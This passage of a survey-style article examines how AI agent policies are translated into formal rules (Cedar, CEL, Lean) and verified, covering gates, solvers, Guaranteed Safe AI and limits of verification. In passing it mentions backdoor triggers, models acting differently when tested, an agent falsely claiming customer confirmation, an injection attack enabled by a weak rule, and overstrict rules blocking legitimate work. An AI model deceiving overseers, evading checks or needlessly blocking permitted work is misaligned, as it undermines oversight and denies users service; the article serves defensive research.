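The revisions explain little of the improvement, because Opus 4.7 was already right 96.7% of the time on its first attempt. The benchmark's answers have been public since 2024, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the figures Dantas and colleagues quote are out of date for the best models on problems of this kind.

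It is less clear how well models handle richer problems. Rosa and colleagues also used PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numerical quantities. Of GPT-5.5's files, 98.3% passed all the automatic checks but only 6.7% matched the reference file. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. Some mismatches are probably harmless. On the Planetarium problems, the same strict comparison rejected 23% of Opus's files although all of them were correct. But other mismatches matter, such as when a file leaves out the quantity the plan should minimise.

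One of the automatic checks used a language model to compare each file with the English description. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's judgements by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. Three of the 12 files it had accepted were unfaithful to the description.

Temporal rules show a similar pattern. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect translations for 11 of 15 requirements and recommends that a person check complex ones that contain an implication. The rule that every confirmed refund must eventually be paid or withdrawn is an implication.

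Some rules also contain words that no formula can define. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the facts of a case and a solver applies the rules to them. This improved results considerably for objective policies, but the gain was limited for subjective ones, such as a ban on messages intended to cause harm, because the model often got the facts wrong. Even if the solver applies such a ban correctly, the result still depends on the model's guess about intent.

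### Compiling a whole document

A real policy document can contain dozens of rules, and nobody has a correct formal version to check a translation against. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* tests its method on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and programmed 23 of the rules by hand.

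The method feeds all 88 rules to a language model, which writes candidate rules in Cedar. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, contradictions, and rules that can never have an effect. A second language model judges whether the candidates preserve the document's meaning, and the first revises them in response.

The researchers replayed recorded runs through the finished Cedar rules. In one set of 300 ordinary runs, the 23 hand-written rules had counted 23% as unsafe, while the Cedar rules blocked 173 runs, or 58%. The researchers attribute the difference to wider coverage of the policy. But the Cedar rules blocked 79 of the 84 runs that tried to change a record, and another 94 that never tried to. Some of these blocks may be correct, since the benchmark's tasks were not designed around a safety policy. But a faulty policy that denied everything would have blocked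 even more runs, so the block rate is poor evidence of a faithful translation. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

*NOMOS* describes several errors in compiled rules. One compilation turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools don't have.

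An ordinary program can find all these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, without a solver or a language model. In the τ²-Bench compilations, this check repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. Six of the 91 candidates from a stronger language model still read an argument that the tool doesn't accept.

At run time, the NOMOS gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer has already confirmed. With the gate, the share of record-changing calls that violated a separate reference version of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Because the gate applies its own rules every time, the remaining violations must come from differences between the compiled rules and the reference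 version, or between the facts each relied on.

A rule can also be well formed and still prevent legitimate work. To find such rules, the compiler replays each rule over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. One rule produced during development would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task. Replay finds rules that are much too strict, but it misses rules that are too weak, because they block very few calls. In a travel task from the AgentDojo benchmark, a compiled rule weaker than the original clause let an attacker add a calendar entry.

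### What a solver can find

Once the rules are formal, a solver can search every possible input for certain kinds of mistake. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing rules. To compare two versions of a rule, the verifier uses the solver Z3 to look for an input on which they produce different results. If no such input exists, the versions are equivalent.

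In Google's first example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An AI agent then shortens it to

is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443.

In CEL, "and" (&&) has higher precedence than "or" (||), so the condition about production now applies only to port 80. The verifier returns port 443 outside production as a counterexample, which tests that covered only production would have missed.

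In the second example, an engineer writes

request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80

and expects it to hold for every request. The verifier replies with port 81. This reveals a gap from 81 to 1024, but the solver can't determine whether requests on those ports should be allowed. Port 443, which the first rule accepts in production, is one of them.

The refund rules could have the same kinds of mistake:

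| Question | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do two rules conflict? | A call that one rule demands and another forbids | The original card has expired, and one rule demands that card while another forbids expired cards |
| Is there a gap? | A case that no rule covers | The customer paid half by card and half by gift card |
| Can a rule ever apply? | Any case that meets its conditions | A rule for orders that are both unpaid and refunded |
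| Did an edit change the rule? | A case that the old and new versions treat differently | The new version no longer requires confirmation for small refunds |

The phrase "a card in the customer's name" would pass all four checks. It conflicts with nothing, leaves no gap and applies to many orders, and there may be no earlier version to compare it with. The solver has only the formula, so it can't detect that the shop meant something else.

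A team can give the solver an invariant, which is a second statement of what the team wants. In Google's third example, the invariant is that no request gets through unless it is approved or comes from an administrator. The verifier finds that the policy admits privileged programs to production even when neither is true. It finds this fault only because somebody wrote the invariant, and an invariant can be wrong or missing. The verifier also returns "inconclusive" when a possible fault depends on an outside function that it can't interpret.

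In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a rule both as a formal statement in Lean and as a program that returns true or false, and the system accepts the program only with a proof that the two always agree. The paper's example is the τ²-Bench rule about where refunds may go. The sentence the model translates allows refunds to "a gift card", but the benchmark's rule allows only an existing one. If the formal statement also leaves out that restriction, the proof will still succeed.

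### Checking the meaning

To catch such omissions, somebody has to compare the formula with the original text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides this into two checks. Coverage means each requirement in the document has at least one formal rule representing it. Faithfulness means the document justifies each formal rule. Enforcement can't restore a condition that is missing from the formal policy. A failed check can also reveal that the document is ambiguous, in which case the company has to decide what it meant.

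Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate part of the comparison:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English.
3. In a third call, it turns that English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The test of this method used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. When the formulas for a rule disagreed, a language model looked for the first faulty step and tried to repair it. A separate model measured how far the English had drifted from the original statute. Rules whose formulas still disagreed after the repairs had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as the others.

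Agreement is evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove one. Suppose the original rule requires an unused confirmation, and the first formula leaves out "unused". The English version will leave it out too, so the second formula will match the first, and both will allow one confirmation to cover two refunds. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the process can settle on a wrong meaning in this way. Disagreement doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong either, because the error may be in a later step.

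A person who knows the policy still has to confirm the result. Checking concrete cases is easier than reading formulas. Most managers could say whether the shop should refund a gift-card purchase to a Mastercard, though few could review a page of Cedar. AWS Greenlight provides such cases by listing the recorded calls that a new rule would have blocked.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

For a refund, the world that matters consists of a few databases, a payment service and a bank. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world and may become more capable than people. They propose three components:

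- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The refund table contains the first two on a small scale. M(s, a) is the world model, and I, the set of safe states, is the specification. The certificate can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that converges on such a limit as the computer runs longer. This estimate is a weaker guarantee because it may still be too low when the computation stops.

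The world model doesn't have to be exact. Let R(s, a) be the set of results that can really follow action a in state s. The proof needs

R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) ⊆ I.

The first inclusion is the tool premise, extended to the rest of the world, and the second is the condition the verifier checks. A cautious modeller can add doubtful results to M, which makes the first inclusion more likely to hold but the second harder to prove. If M contains every imaginable result, no action passes the check, because some of those results are disasters.

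The main argument for this approach is that tests can't rule out rare or hidden failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone who tampers with a model can plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

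The comparison with bridge engineering supports the use of models, but engineers rely on approximate theories, measured material properties and wide safety margins without proving that a bridge will stand in every possible world. Their models also leave out most of what happens around the bridge, which is harder to justify for an AI system that can act on its surroundings in many ways.

### What is hard to model

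The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it argues, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data is very hard to obtain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that some proposals would require centuries of progress in microbiology, since biologists can't yet explain what much of the body's RNA does.

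Social effects are hard to model because people react to the system. In their case against testing, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a million safe miles may be weak evidence of a self-driving car's future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A world model built from the same miles would have the same problem. A modeller could allow for this change in advance, but only if they anticipated it.

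The specification has a similar difficulty. A rule such as "Never harm a human" requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and ideally setting the acceptable level of risk through public deliberation.

Supporters reply that AI is making proofs and formal models much easier to produce, so the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to the future. The machine-written proofs of 2026 confirm this for software. The talk also welcomes verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. However easy proofs become, researchers still have to learn what an unfamiliar molecule does in the body before anyone can put that knowledge into a world model, though AI may speed up that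 research too.

How much of the world a model must include depends on the property being verified. Proving that no refund goes to another card requires a model of payments, while proving that no customer is worse off after a refund would require a model of each customer's finances. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, so a narrow specification makes the modeling task much smaller but also guarantees less.

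Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to build such a system, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The original plan included a general-purpose process for producing AI systems with guarantees. In a November 2025 interview, the programme's director said that ARIA had dropped its selection of a team for that part (ARIA, 2025). The agency instead broadened its work on mathematical tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, so that they would also cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems.

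The programme has since changed leadership, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* divides the work into tools and applications, and treats which systems and behaviours can be modelled formally as a research topic. Software and chips are a sensible place to start because people design them from exact descriptions, which give a world model a much firmer basis than biology or social behaviour does.

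### An argument that verification must be incomplete

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limits are not only practical. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

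Let x record one action of an AI system, together with its input and the policy, and let P(x) mean that the action complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system whose proofs a computer can list, there is a threshold above which the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system can prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.
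2. Write a program that lists all proofs until it finds one for the chosen n, and then prints the x in it.
3. This program contains only the rules of the proof system and the number n, so its length is at most c + O(log n) for some constant c.
4. The program prints x, so K(x) is at most c + O(log n), which is less than n when n is large.
5. But the system is sound and has proved that K(x) is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

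The theorem is correct, but the contradiction doesn't depend on P(x). It arises only from the difficulty of proving that a text is complex, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible above some level of complexity. The theorem therefore doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant action above a given complexity, because certifying an action requires proving P(x), not K(x) > n.

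The refund rule is a counterexample. Suppose x contains a refund request, the order record and a million random digits in the notes field, so its complexity is enormous. To check the rule, a program only has to compare two card numbers, and the steps of that comparison prove that the refund complies. The same short program works for every order, however complex. More generally, if a program can always decide whether an action complies with a policy, even a modest proof system can certify every compliant action by following the program's steps.

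As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each action carry its own proof. This design is reasonable, but it conflicts with the conclusion. A fixed program that checks attached proofs is a fixed verifier, so if the conclusion were true, some compliant actions would have no proof that it could accept.

Formal verification has real limits, such as the undecidability of verifying closed loops with neural agents. But these results apply to whole classes of systems, while an engineer needs a proof about only one system and can choose a design that makes the proof possible.

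### Designing for the verifier

Cedar is an example of such a choice. According to *SymCert*, its designers made sure that questions about Cedar policies translate exactly into a part of logic where a solver can always, in principle, find the answer. Such questions include whether a policy ever grants unintended access and whether two policies are equivalent. The tradeoff is that Cedar doesn't remember earlier requests, so another program must supply the history for any rule about the order of events.

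An agent's model can also write a program for the whole task instead of sending tool calls one at a time. The program includes contracts and explanations that make it easy to analyse, and it runs only if a verifier shows that it follows the rules. The plans that Soteria checks with Dafny are a partial example. For a refund, the program could look up the original card, ask for confirmation and pass that card to the payment tool. The verifier could then prove that no other card can reach the tool, without analysing the model that wrote the program.

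The verifier may reject a harmless program because it can't find a proof. That makes the agent less useful but not less safe, and the model can try again with a simpler program. If a second language model does the checking, it should produce a proof that an ordinary program can verify, because the second model's answer alone would guarantee nothing.

This arrangement depends on the model's cooperation only to get work done. A sound verifier will reject a forbidden program even if the model writes obscure code, whether through inability or on purpose. But if the model keeps submitting programs that nobody can verify, the customer never gets the refund.
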